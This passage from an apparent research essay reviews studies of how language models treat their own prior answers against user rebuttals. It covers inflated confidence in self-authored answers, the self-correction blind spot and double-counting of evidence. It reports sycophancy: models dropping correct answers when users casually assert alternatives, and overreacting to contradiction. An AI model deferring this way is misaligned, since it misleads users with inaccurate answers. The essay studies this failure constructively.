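| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.0 (Qwen 3 30B) | 31.2 (Gemma 3 4B) | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 35.4 (Qwen 3 30B) | 11.2 |
| Choice of phrase | 26.8 | 2.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 46.1 (Qwen 3 30B) | 22.2 |

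Confidence rose in every model, but the size of the rise depended a good deal on how it was measured. Qwen 3 30B, for example, had the smallest rise of the six models by one measure and the largest by the other two. The effect was generally smaller on other question sets. It averaged between 8 and 11 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and between 7.5 and 19.6 points on a version of MMLU without listed options.

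Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between about 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's turn, and between about 198% and 315% when they were in the model's turn. The models overrated most answers in both turns, but more so in their own.

Testing all four options helps to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of belief and predictability. Three of the four are wrong, and the models would seldom have chosen many of them. The rise is a change in confidence in the same answer, so it can't come from the model believing that answer. It also doesn't seem to require text that the model was likely to write.

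The design also limits what the average shows about disputes, because the average mostly covers wrong options that the researchers planted, while a dispute usually concerns an answer the model chose. The model may already be quite confident in such an answer, which leaves less room for its confidence to rise. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' plots, the difference was most pronounced for some wrong answers that the models confidently rejected when they appeared in the user's turn but assigned up to 60% confidence when they appeared in the model's own turn.

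The two prompts also differ in wording. In the version with the model's turn, the user asks how confident it is that "your answer" is correct, and in the other version that "the answer" is correct. Some of the rise may therefore come from the word "your", since Chae and colleagues had already found that such a label raises ratings of the same text. This hardly matters for an ordinary dispute, in which the user is likely to say "your answer" anyway, but we can't attribute the whole effect to the chat format.

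Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast their result with sycophancy, since a model that deferred to users should be more confident in the user's answer. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the user's message introduced the text as a question "with answer" and did not claim to agree with the answer. A user who insists on Saturn puts much more pressure on the model.

Ownership also isn't the main source of overconfidence in these models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, this time reading confidence from the probabilities of the four options, with no answer in the context. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Training the models as assistants raised this error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and putting the question in the chat format added only 2.7. A model may therefore be overconfident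 in its initial answer before seeing it.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's turn

Higher confidence matters most when the initial answer is wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models fix an error less often when it is in their own turn than when the same error is in the user's message. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3." The model can then continue its reply or stop. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn.

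Tsui made three sets of such problems. One has 286 trivial questions with simple slips, and another has 1,313 school mathematics problems into whose solutions GPT-4.1 had inserted errors. The third has 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. The measure, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

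$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. If a model with that average recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn, it would recover from about 28 of 100 in its own. Two Claude models, whose developer lets users write the start of a reply, had smaller but still large blind spots.

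| Model | Problems | Right answer, error in user's turn | Right answer, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial questions | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School mathematics | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder problems | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial questions | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | School mathematics | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
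| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder problems | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 sticks with wrong answers to the trivial questions because they appear as its own earlier answers. It can tell which of two numbers is larger, so ignorance doesn't explain these failures. Low perplexity doesn't explain them well either, because a model would almost never answer 1 + 1 with "The answer is 3."

However, an answer's place in the prompt affects more than whose answer it appears to be. "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply in the model's turn, so the model is most likely to stop there, whereas the same sentence in the user's turn calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate whose turn the error is in from its position in the conversation, and limits the claims to conversational role instead of authorship. A model facing a dispute always gets a new turn, so it should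 be more likely to notice an error than Tsui's models were when continuing their own replies. This may be why Kumaran and colleagues' model corrected most of the planted wrong answers about even numbers.

The blind spot is also much smaller for a model's natural errors. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to notice, and presented them in the user's turn. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on how many of its own errors a model could have caught. A model may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case it would make little difference whose answer it was.

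### What might cause the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot largely to training data. In five common datasets for training assistants, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in a dataset written by reasoning models contains 170 of them. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from another such dataset reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.

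Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which shows that many models could correct the error if prompted to look again. But every problem in the three sets contains an error, so a prompt that made a model doubt everything would also do well. Adding "Wait" might be unhelpful in a conversation where the model's first answer is right.

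Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded their activations at the last token of the error in both versions of the prompt and averaged the difference. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error in its own turn made it more likely to correct the error. A difference computed on the school mathematics problems also worked on the other sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was too small to show a clear change. These models therefore seem to represent whose turn a text is in separately from its content, and this affects whether they correct errors in it.

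The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it probably works in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that methods for improving self-correction do not formally explain why producing a token makes its error harder for a model to detect.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some had a negative one, meaning they recovered from errors in their own turn slightly more often than from errors in the user's turn. Their training contains many examples of writers correcting their own mistakes, but this does not necessarily make them more likely to abandon an answer they have already given. Across all types of advice in Kumaran and colleagues' trials, o1-preview changed its answer 42.6% of the time when it could not see that answer and 18.1% of the time when it could. The researchers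 could not check whether seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence, because OpenAI did not expose the token probabilities.

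## How a model weighs a user's alternative answer

Models often give up an answer on much weaker evidence than they should need. If they judged answers by familiarity alone, they would reject most alternatives, because a user's answer is usually less predictable to a model than its own.

### Advice that disagrees with the model

In a two-turn experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a fictitious adviser sometimes named the option Gemma 3 12B had not chosen. Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of these trials when its initial answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible.

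Gemma should switch when the adviser's accuracy exceeds Gemma's confidence, so whether those rates are too high depends on how often that happened. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time, using 10,000 questions per condition with the initial answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
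|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The prompt stated that 50% was random chance, so the first adviser's advice was no better than a guess. Gemma still switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. It treated an adviser who was right 60% of the time like one who was right 92% of the time. Its willingness to switch dropped steeply once its confidence passed the threshold for each adviser. With advisers more accurate than 70%, it switched nearly every time.

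Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in Gemma's confidence by the change an ideal observer would have made. With the initial answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far. With the answer visible, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, after they subtracted the boost that comes from seeing the answer. The exact ratios are a little unreliable because the ideal change is tiny when the adviser is barely better than chance, which inflates the ratio, and zero when the adviser's accuracy is 50%. The thresholds in the table don't rely on this division, and they show the same overreaction.

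Trusting advisers too much would not by itself explain Gemma's mistake, because its response to agreement was close to ideal. Suppose Gemma is 70% confident and an adviser who is 60% accurate agrees with it. Its confidence should rise to 78%, but treating the adviser as 92% accurate would raise it to 96%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, but argue that sycophancy normally means giving too much weight to agreement as well as disagreement. They therefore propose that models are oversensitive to contradiction in general, and that this is separate from the tendency to stand by a visible answer.

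### Two errors that nearly cancel

In an ordinary dispute, the contradiction lowers the model's confidence too far, while seeing its own answer raises it. The table shows the combined effect for opposing advice. The last two columns give the model's final confidence in its initial answer minus the ideal observer's, so a negative number means underconfidence.

| Model | Changed answer, initial answer hidden | Changed answer, initial answer visible | Confidence vs ideal, hidden | Confidence vs ideal, visible |
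|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.312 | −0.250 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

When the initial answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B ended up slightly overconfident, and the confidence of the 27B version was almost exactly right. But neither model weighed the advice well. Each made two large errors in opposite directions, which largely cancelled out because they happened to be similar in size.

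Once an adviser disagreed, letting GPT-4o see its initial answer made little difference, and it still switched answers in 83.8% of trials. Its confidence ended 25 points below the ideal. Part of that gap may come from the message's invitation to change its answer, which seemed to lower GPT-4o's confidence even when the adviser was silent.

Even for the Gemma models, the errors cancel only on average. The score lets overconfidence on some questions offset underconfidence on others, and it pools advisers whose accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. Real users rarely come with a stated accuracy. Because the errors offset each other, correcting only one can make a model worse. Hiding the initial answer from Gemma 3 12B would replace a small overconfidence with an underconfidence more than three times as large.

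### The same alternative as a rebuttal and side by side

In these trials, the adviser was another language model that gave only a single letter as advice. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied a setting closer to a conversation. They asked whether a model treats an alternative answer differently when a user sends it as a rebuttal than when it appears beside the initial answer in one prompt.

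Kim and Khashabi took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered them with step-by-step reasoning: DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. For each model, they found questions that another model had answered differently, and used the other model's answer and reasoning as the alternative. The initial answer was right in about half of these pairs, and the alternative was right in the rest.

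In the rebuttal version, the model saw its own reply and then a user's message containing the other model's full reasoning. In the side-by-side version, a single prompt contained the question and both replies, labelled only as the first and second response. On average, the models accepted the alternative 56.1% of the time as a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time side by side. The gap was widest for the Llama models; Llama 3.3 70B, for example, accepted 86.0% of rebuttals but only 56.5% of the same alternatives side by side. Only GPT-4o mini accepted the alternative less often as a rebuttal (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%). The differences for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini were not statistically significant.

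Most of these models favored the alternative more when it came as a user's objection than when the two answers appeared side by side. A preference for their own answers would predict the opposite, because the chat format in the rebuttal version marks the initial answer as the model's own, while the side-by-side prompt does not name the author of either reply. For these models, any advantage the initial answer gained from being in the model's turn was smaller than the advantage the alternative gained from being a user's objection.

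The prompts differ in another way that could account for part of the gap. The side-by-side prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before concluding, while the rebuttal prompt told it to reply with only a letter. A model with room to reason may catch mistakes it would miss when answering at once, whether or not a user is involved. The side-by-side version also doesn't control for position bias, because its labels are fixed.

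### Reasons and phrasing

Kim and Khashabi then varied the user's message. Three formal versions asked the model to assess the other model's answer, presented with all, about half or none of the reasoning behind it. Three other versions were casual. The table shows averages across the eight models.

| Form of the alternative | Accepted overall | Accepted when the initial answer was right | Accepted when the initial answer was wrong |
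|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Formal, half of the reasoning | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal, answer only | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Short remark on where the two arguments part | 48.6% | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| Side by side, full reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |

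Whatever form the alternative took, the models switched to it more often when their initial answer was wrong than when it was right, so they were responding partly to the merits. The gap between the last two columns measures how well they told the two cases apart. It is widest when the answers are presented side by side (24.6 points) and narrower for "The answer should be C." (17.1 points), which made the models abandon three-quarters of their correct answers.

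Good reasoning also made rebuttals more persuasive. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both arguments on a 25-point scale in 319 of the full-reasoning disputes. On average, the rebuttal's argument scored 0.89 points higher than the model's own when the model accepted the rebuttal, and 2.58 points lower when the model kept its answer.

The most striking comparison is between the two messages that contain only an answer, with the formal one at 24.1% and the casual one at 84.5%. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual, assertive phrasing can persuade models more than detailed reasoning does, which is the opposite of what you would expect if models discounted text unlike their own formal prose. But the two messages differ in more than tone. "The answer should be C" is a flat claim about what is correct, and a model could reasonably treat it as coming from someone with the answer key. The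 formal message presents C as something to assess and includes an instruction to weigh it against the model's earlier analysis. The drop from full to half reasoning also has more than one possible cause, because the shortened version replaced a run of sentences with dots, which made it less coherent as well as shorter.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed the user's disagreement and varied the length of the argument. They had each of seven models write complete arguments of one, three, five or ten sentences for the wrong options of 2,052 MMLU questions. The model then answered each question in a new session. If it was right, it received one of these arguments with a neutral remark that the reasoning supported another choice.

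With their reasoning modes switched off, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Qwen3.5 35B 17.5%. The argument's length made little difference on average, with abandonment rates of 48.4% for one sentence and 50.2% for ten. The two smaller Qwen models gave way more often to longer arguments, while GPT-5.1 seemed to give way slightly less often. So models can yield to an argument even when no user is pressing them, and longer arguments are not reliably more persuasive.

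To test the effect of ownership, Nikeghbal and colleagues repeated the test with a note saying, truthfully, that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven models gave way more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5 4B. The wording of the argument was the same, so its predictability cannot explain the increase. An ownership label that helps the initial answer in a normal dispute can evidently also help the alternative when attached to it.

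### When the alternative is improbable

A model should more strongly resist an alternative that seems very unlikely to be true. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether models do this, using documents instead of a user. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and dates, each with a passage that contained the answer, and then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts. For example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, while the original passage gave 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the passage was changed to 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when it was changed to 300 mg.

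Across the models, acceptance of the passage's answer fell as its value moved further from the model's own. Acceptance also fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for each ten-point rise in the probability the model gave its own answer. Even at the steepest rate, a model that gave its answer a probability of 100% would accept the passage's answer only about 22 points less often than one that gave it 50%. When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

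Later work disagrees about how much a model's certainty keeps it from following supplied text that contradicts its memory. *Task Matters* (2025) also finds that models rely more on memory when the supplied text is less plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds almost no effect of certainty in four of five models. Those four followed the supplied text 96.7% to 100% of the time on questions where they were least certain and 94.0% to 98.7% of the time where they were most certain. The paper points out that swapping a single name in a passage can make it incoherent and so signal that something is wrong, whereas models in earlier experiments followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The fluency of the text may therefore matter as well as the plausibility of the claim.

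For answers suggested by a user, *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that the mere mention of an option generally raises its token probability, however implausible it was before. That does not mean the model will choose it. A small rise can tip a close decision and leave a firm one unchanged, which is why counts of changed answers are hard to interpret. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two things. They measure how far the model's own answer leads the alternative in log-probability, and then how much of that lead a suggestion removes:

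$$\text{push}=\ln\frac{p_0(\text{initial})}{p_0(\text{alternative})}-\ln\frac{p_s(\text{initial})}{p_s(\text{alternative})}$$

Here p₀ is a probability before the suggestion and p_s is the same probability after it. Suppose a model gives Jupiter 70% and Saturn 10%, and after a user suggests Saturn, it gives them 48% and 24%. Jupiter's lead, the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities, falls from 1.95 to 0.69. The push is therefore 1.25, and the model keeps Jupiter. If they had started at 40% and 30%, the lead would have been only 0.29, and the same push would have changed the answer to Saturn.

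By Bayes' rule, an opposing adviser who is right 80% of the time on a two-option question should produce a push of 1.39 on this scale (the natural logarithm of four), whatever the model believed before. A push of that size reverses only decisions with a smaller lead, so an ideal observer should change its mind much less often when its lead is large.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to finished assistants. When a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, most of the versions trained as assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A push of fixed strength would have overturned loosely held answers more often. Yao and colleagues describe the behaviour as compliance with a disagreement rather than an update on evidence. Base models mostly kept their answers under a plain objection,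 which suggests that later training produces this behaviour. But when a claim came before the question, all the base models already gave it more weight if it came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable source.

Larger models seem to take better account of their own certainty, though imperfectly. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) replayed the answers of eleven frontier models with and without a line of pushback. Pushback had several times more effect when the model was nearly undecided. But in the models it affected most, about half of the total effect still came from questions they had answered with certainty. The models' rankings for resisting an opposing opinion were almost unrelated to their rankings for resisting a bare challenge, so a model that withstands "Are you sure?" may still yield to "I think it's Saturn."

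### The same claim in different words

All of these studies vary how probable the alternative is as a claim. A model is right to resist a claim it has good reason to think false. The suspicion about familiarity is instead that the model gives a claim less credit because it would not have written the user's sentence.

The nearest test is a benchmark from Du, Wastl and colleagues' *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026). They took 3,462 facts, replaced the answer in each with a false one, and expressed every false claim in 19 ways. For example, the claim that London is the capital of France could appear as a plain statement, a reminder, a rumour, a sarcastic remark or a formal sentence about "the sovereign capital of the French Republic". The model then had to say whether the true answer was correct and whether the false one was. They counted how often the model sided with the false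 claim on facts it had known beforehand. They tested 18 models and could use the results of 16.

Sentences addressed to a child, reminders, formal sentences and appeals to authority persuaded models more than average. Counterfactuals, questions, weakly worded claims and reports of what someone else believes persuaded them less. Much of this is reasonable, because "might be" and "my brother believes" offer weaker support than a plain statement. Informal wording, the form closest to "Saturn's got the most", did not differ significantly from the average. If unfamiliar wording made models much less likely to accept a claim, informal wording should have been significantly less persuasive than average. But Du and colleagues did not measure perplexity, and their models had not already given an answer.

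No published experiment appears to have varied only the perplexity of a user's wording while holding the claim fixed in a dispute. The parts for one exist, and it could run as follows:

1. Ask an open model a large set of questions with checkable answers. Record each initial answer and the model's calibrated confidence in it, and choose an alternative for each question. Make the alternative right in about half the cases.
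2. Write many versions of the user's message that put forward this alternative. *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewords text while trying to keep its meaning, can paraphrase, change the reading level and translate a sentence into another language and back.
3. Have people check that the versions make the same claim with the same certainty, and that none makes the user sound more or less knowledgeable. Discard the rest. Keep the versions in one language and at similar length, since judges favour English even when perplexity is equal.
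4. Calculate how predictable each version is to the model, leaving out the word that names the alternative. The improbability of "Saturn" is legitimate evidence, but that of "'s got" is not.
5. For every question, keep one predictable and one unpredictable version, send each as a rebuttal to the same initial answer, and compare the push.

If perplexity matters, the predictable version of a claim should produce a larger push than the less predictable version, whether the alternative is right or wrong. If the two pushes are equal, wording does not explain why the model keeps or drops its answer. For questions with more than a few possible answers, the targeted persuasion score from *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) could replace the push, because it measures how far a text shifts the whole distribution of answers towards a chosen one.

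Step 3 is the hardest. A message full of typing errors is less predictable, but it may also suggest a careless user, and a model that trusted it less for that reason would not be showing a bias towards familiar text. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer when nothing is in dispute. In *perturber*'s tests, this sometimes happened even though a second model had rated the two versions as equivalent. The experiment therefore needs a baseline in which the same differences in wording appear in a message that doesn't propose an answer.

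Testing a second model would resolve most of the remaining doubts. The researchers could look for pairs of wordings that the two models rank in opposite order of predictability. If perplexity is the cause, each model should yield more to the wording it finds more predictable. Politeness, polish and apparent expertise are the same for both models, so they could not easily produce this reversal. Such pairs may be scarce, because models trained on similar text tend to find the same sentences predictable, and the researchers might have to generate hundreds of wordings per question to find them.

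The more important part of the suspicion concerns the initial answer, which the same procedure could test. The researchers would replace the model's reply with a less familiar wording of the same claim, leave it in the model's turn, and check whether the user's rebuttal then has more effect.

The experiment would need to be fairly large, because the effect is probably small. Suppose familiar wording adds 0.2 to the push, enough to move a model from 50% to 55%, and the difference between the two versions has a standard deviation of 2 across questions. Detecting the effect four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level would then take about 780 questions.

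## When a model's familiarity with its answer is counted twice as evidence

When a model assigns its own answer a higher probability than the alternative, preferring that answer is often reasonable, because a calibrated probability is evidence that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues found that when strong judges favored their own answers on mathematics problems, those answers were nearly always correct.

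But the model's initial confidence already includes this evidence. Suppose a user proposes a different answer, and the model compares the two using the same probabilities that produced its original answer. The original will usually look better. If the model treats that result as new evidence, it counts the same evidence twice.

### How the error changes the answer

In the earlier example, a calibrated model is 70% confident in one of two answers, and a user who is right 80% of the time gives the other. If the model's answer is Jupiter and the user's is Saturn, the user's objection divides the model's odds on Jupiter by four.

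Now suppose the model first compares the two answers, favours its own, and treats this verdict as 3 to 1 evidence for Jupiter. It is then assuming that it would be three times as likely to favour Jupiter if Jupiter were right as if Jupiter were wrong.

| Stage | Evidence counted once | Verdict counted as new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence in Jupiter | 70% (odds 2.33) | 70% (odds 2.33) |
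| After the model's own verdict | 70% (odds 2.33) | 87.5% (odds 7) |
| After the user's objection | 37% (odds 0.58) | 64% (odds 1.75) |

The model should switch to Saturn, but double counting makes it keep Jupiter. In 100 disputes like this one, the initial answer would be right about 37 times and the user's about 63 times. Counting the verdict as 3 to 1 evidence causes the mistake, but any ratio above about 1.7 to 1 would too.

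The 3 to 1 ratio could even come from an accurate measurement. Suppose a calibrated model answers 840 two-option questions. It is 90% confident on 100 of them, 70% confident on another 100, and guessing on the other 640, so it gets 90, 70 and 320 right. As a judge, it backs its own answer whenever it wasn't guessing and otherwise declares a tie. It then backs 160 of its 480 right answers (a third) and 40 of its 360 wrong ones (a ninth), so it is three times as likely to back a right answer as a wrong one.

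This ratio is useful to someone who knows nothing about the model's confidence. It is useless for the 100 answers with 70% confidence, because the model backed all of them and 70 were right. The ratio that belongs in the calculation is

$$\frac{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{initial correct},K)}{P(\text{verdict}\mid\text{alternative correct},K)}$$

where K is everything that went into the initial confidence. If K alone determines the verdict, both probabilities are 1, and the verdict should change nothing. Asking again doesn't help either. Three identical verdicts, each counted at 3 to 1, would raise the model's confidence from 70% to 98% without any new information.

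It is not known whether models double-count in this way. Kumaran and colleagues measured a rise in Gemma's confidence when it could see its earlier answer. Double counting would produce this rise, but so would a simple pull towards consistency.

### When a second look adds evidence

A second look is informative if it could have exposed a mistake that the first look missed. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, gives the example of working out your share of a restaurant bill in your head and getting $43. Learning that a reliable friend also got $43 should make you more confident, but noticing that you got $43 shouldn't, because your own answer can't serve as a check on itself. In another version, you do the sum on paper, check it, and then repeat it in several ways on a calculator. You can then be extremely confident, because these methods are very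 unlikely to all give the same wrong answer.

How much evidence a second check adds depends on how independent its errors are from those of the first. Suppose the model in the planets example uses a second method that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first method's. If the second method also gives Jupiter, the model's confidence should rise from 70% to 90%, and the user's objection should then bring it back to 70%. If the second method instead repeats the first answer half the time, its agreement favors Jupiter by only 1.5 to 1. The model's confidence should then rise to 78% and fall to 47% when the user objects, so the model should narrowly prefer Saturn.

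For a language model, several kinds of second look can add evidence:

- working through the problem step by step, if the first answer came without reasoning
- running a calculation in a program
- reading a source, such as a current list of known moons
- asking another system whose mistakes differ from the model's own

None of these is automatically independent. The model may have learned its mistake from an out-of-date page that names Jupiter. Reasoning written after the answer adds no evidence if the model would have argued equally well for Saturn after answering Saturn.

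Trying again is a less clear case. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either a particular run of reasoning or reasoning of that type. Adding up a bill again in your head is a new run of the same type, so it may catch a slip but not a rule you learned wrongly. Likewise, a model that reasons through a problem again may avoid an arithmetic slip but will probably repeat a false belief about Jupiter. If its answer is a single letter, drawing another letter from the same probabilities adds nothing to a confidence already based on them.

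An answer can also keep looking right when there is good reason to doubt it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two people who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and are extremely accurate, though not perfect. If they disagree about a number, each should become less confident, even though their own answer still seems obviously correct to them. A model's initial answer will probably keep looking right to it in the same way, because a user's objection doesn't change what the model learned in training.

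### Judging the user without relying on the disputed answer

Philosophers discuss a similar problem, peer disagreement, which concerns what to believe when someone as capable and well informed as you reaches the opposite conclusion. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, asks you to imagine judging many horse races with a friend you consider as good a judge as yourself. Suppose that whenever you disagreed, you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After many disagreements, you would be extremely confident that you were the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga finds this absurd and compares it to testing your eyesight by using your own eyes to confirm that the walls that look red to you are red.

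His alternative is the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in such a disagreement. Despite the name, you give both opinions equal weight only if you consider the other person as reliable as you are.

This method gives the same answer for the planets example. Suppose the model has 1,000 questions on which it is 70% confident, and the user's mistakes are independent of its own. The model is right and the user wrong on 140 of them, and the user is right and the model wrong on 240. The model is therefore right in 140 of their 380 disagreements, or 37%. It can work this out before seeing any particular question. A model that double-counted would estimate that it was right in about 242 of the 380 and, like the judge of the horse races, would overestimate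 its record.

Elga allows your reaction to the other person's answer to count. If you think a restaurant bill comes to $28 each and your friend says $280, you can reasonably trust your own figure, because you would have expected to be right in most disagreements where the other answer seemed absurd. If your friend finds $28 equally absurd, that reason may disappear. A model can therefore consider how implausible the other answer seems, but only to the extent that such reactions have been right in the past, and only if its initial confidence did not already reflect them.

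Christensen's stricter rule, which he calls Independence, is that you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion when deciding how much weight to give someone else's. This prevents you from arguing that because your answer is true, the other person must be wrong and you can ignore the disagreement.

A model can also count its belief in Jupiter twice, first in its initial confidence and again in its estimate of the user's accuracy. Suppose it decides that a user who says Saturn can't be very reliable, and lowers that estimate from 80% to 60%. Its confidence in Jupiter then ends at 61% instead of 37%, so it keeps its answer.

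Independence sometimes allows you to keep your answer when someone disagrees. In Christensen's 2007 paper, a friend claims that each person's share of the bill is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can dismiss this figure because you have also used a more reliable kind of reasoning (no share can exceed the total), and your friend probably hasn't. Christensen considers the worry that this is only "using the reason for my assessment of P over again", where P is the disputed claim. He replies that you are justified by the reliability of the method, which you could have assessed without knowing the answer. A model that has checked a current list of moons can keep its answer for the same reason.

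### The objection that the original evidence still counts

Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view neglects the evidence that two people who disagree started with. Two equally able people might study the same evidence and end up 80% and 20% confident in a hypothesis. On the equal weight view, as Kelly describes it, both should then move to 50%, whichever of them read the evidence correctly. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far if the evidence supports 20%. He still thinks the person who was right should usually move a little, because a capable person's disagreement is evidence too.

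This objection does little to weaken the calculation for the planets, because the initial confidence already takes the original evidence into account. If the model's knowledge supported 95% confidence in Jupiter, and the model had that confidence, the same challenge from the user would lower it only to 83%, and the model should keep its answer.

A model that has misread its own evidence is harder to assess. Suppose its evidence supports 95% confidence in its answer, but it is only 70% confident and falls to 37% after the objection. Kelly would say that 37% is unreasonable for this model because its total evidence supports more. Christensen can agree, since he replies to Kelly that Independence governs how to respond to the disagreement and does not undo earlier mistakes. Both views give the model a reason to recheck its evidence, but neither gives it a reason to treat repeating its first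 judgement as a correction.

Kelly and Christensen disagree about how a person's own opinion should count as evidence. Kelly includes it in your total evidence, along with the other person's opinion and the evidence you both started with. Two equally strong opinions on opposite sides then roughly balance, and the original evidence can tip the result. Christensen accepts this for an outsider who looks at the evidence and hears both opinions, but not for the two people who disagree, because each one's own opinion is only their reading of the original evidence.

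Kelly gives no formula, but the planets example shows how much depends on this:

- **The model itself:** It has 70% confidence and one objection from a user who is right 80% of the time, so its confidence should be 37%.
- **A second model:** It reaches 70% confidence in Jupiter on its own, then learns that the first model agrees and the user doesn't. If the first model is right 70% of the time and all their mistakes are independent, the second model's confidence should be 58%.

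If the first model also ended at 58%, it would be counting its own answer as if another model had given it. A fresh copy of the first model would not count as a second model either, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

One of Kelly's arguments supports Christensen here. Kelly imagines someone who, thinking alone, becomes 70% confident in a claim and then notices that confidence. If opinions settled what was reasonable to believe, 70% would become reasonable simply because the person believed it, however poor the evidence. Kelly intends this as an objection to the equal weight view, but it applies just as well to a model that treats its preference for an answer as evidence for that answer.

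Philosophers have not settled whether disagreement should substantially lower your confidence. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) defends the view that it should, but concedes that this view has "received largely negative attention". The case against double counting follows from the rules of probability alone, so it does not depend on that view. Independence is a stronger requirement, because it also restricts how a model may judge the person who disagrees.

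### Users who are mistaken or dishonest

A model may have good reason to distrust a user, who could be guessing, misinformed or trying to make it give a wrong answer. The user's reliability affects how much the objection should count, but it is a separate term in the calculation. The table shows the model's final confidence in Jupiter, starting from 70%, for users of different accuracy.

| How often the user is right | Evidence counted once | Own verdict also counted at 3 to 1 |
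|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 61% | 82% |
| 70% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 37% | 64% |
| 90% | 21% | 44% |

Disagreement from a user who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence, and disagreement from a user who is usually wrong should increase it. A user's unreliability can therefore justify keeping an answer without any double counting. But a model that double-counts switches only if the user is right more than 87.5% of the time, when 70% should be enough.

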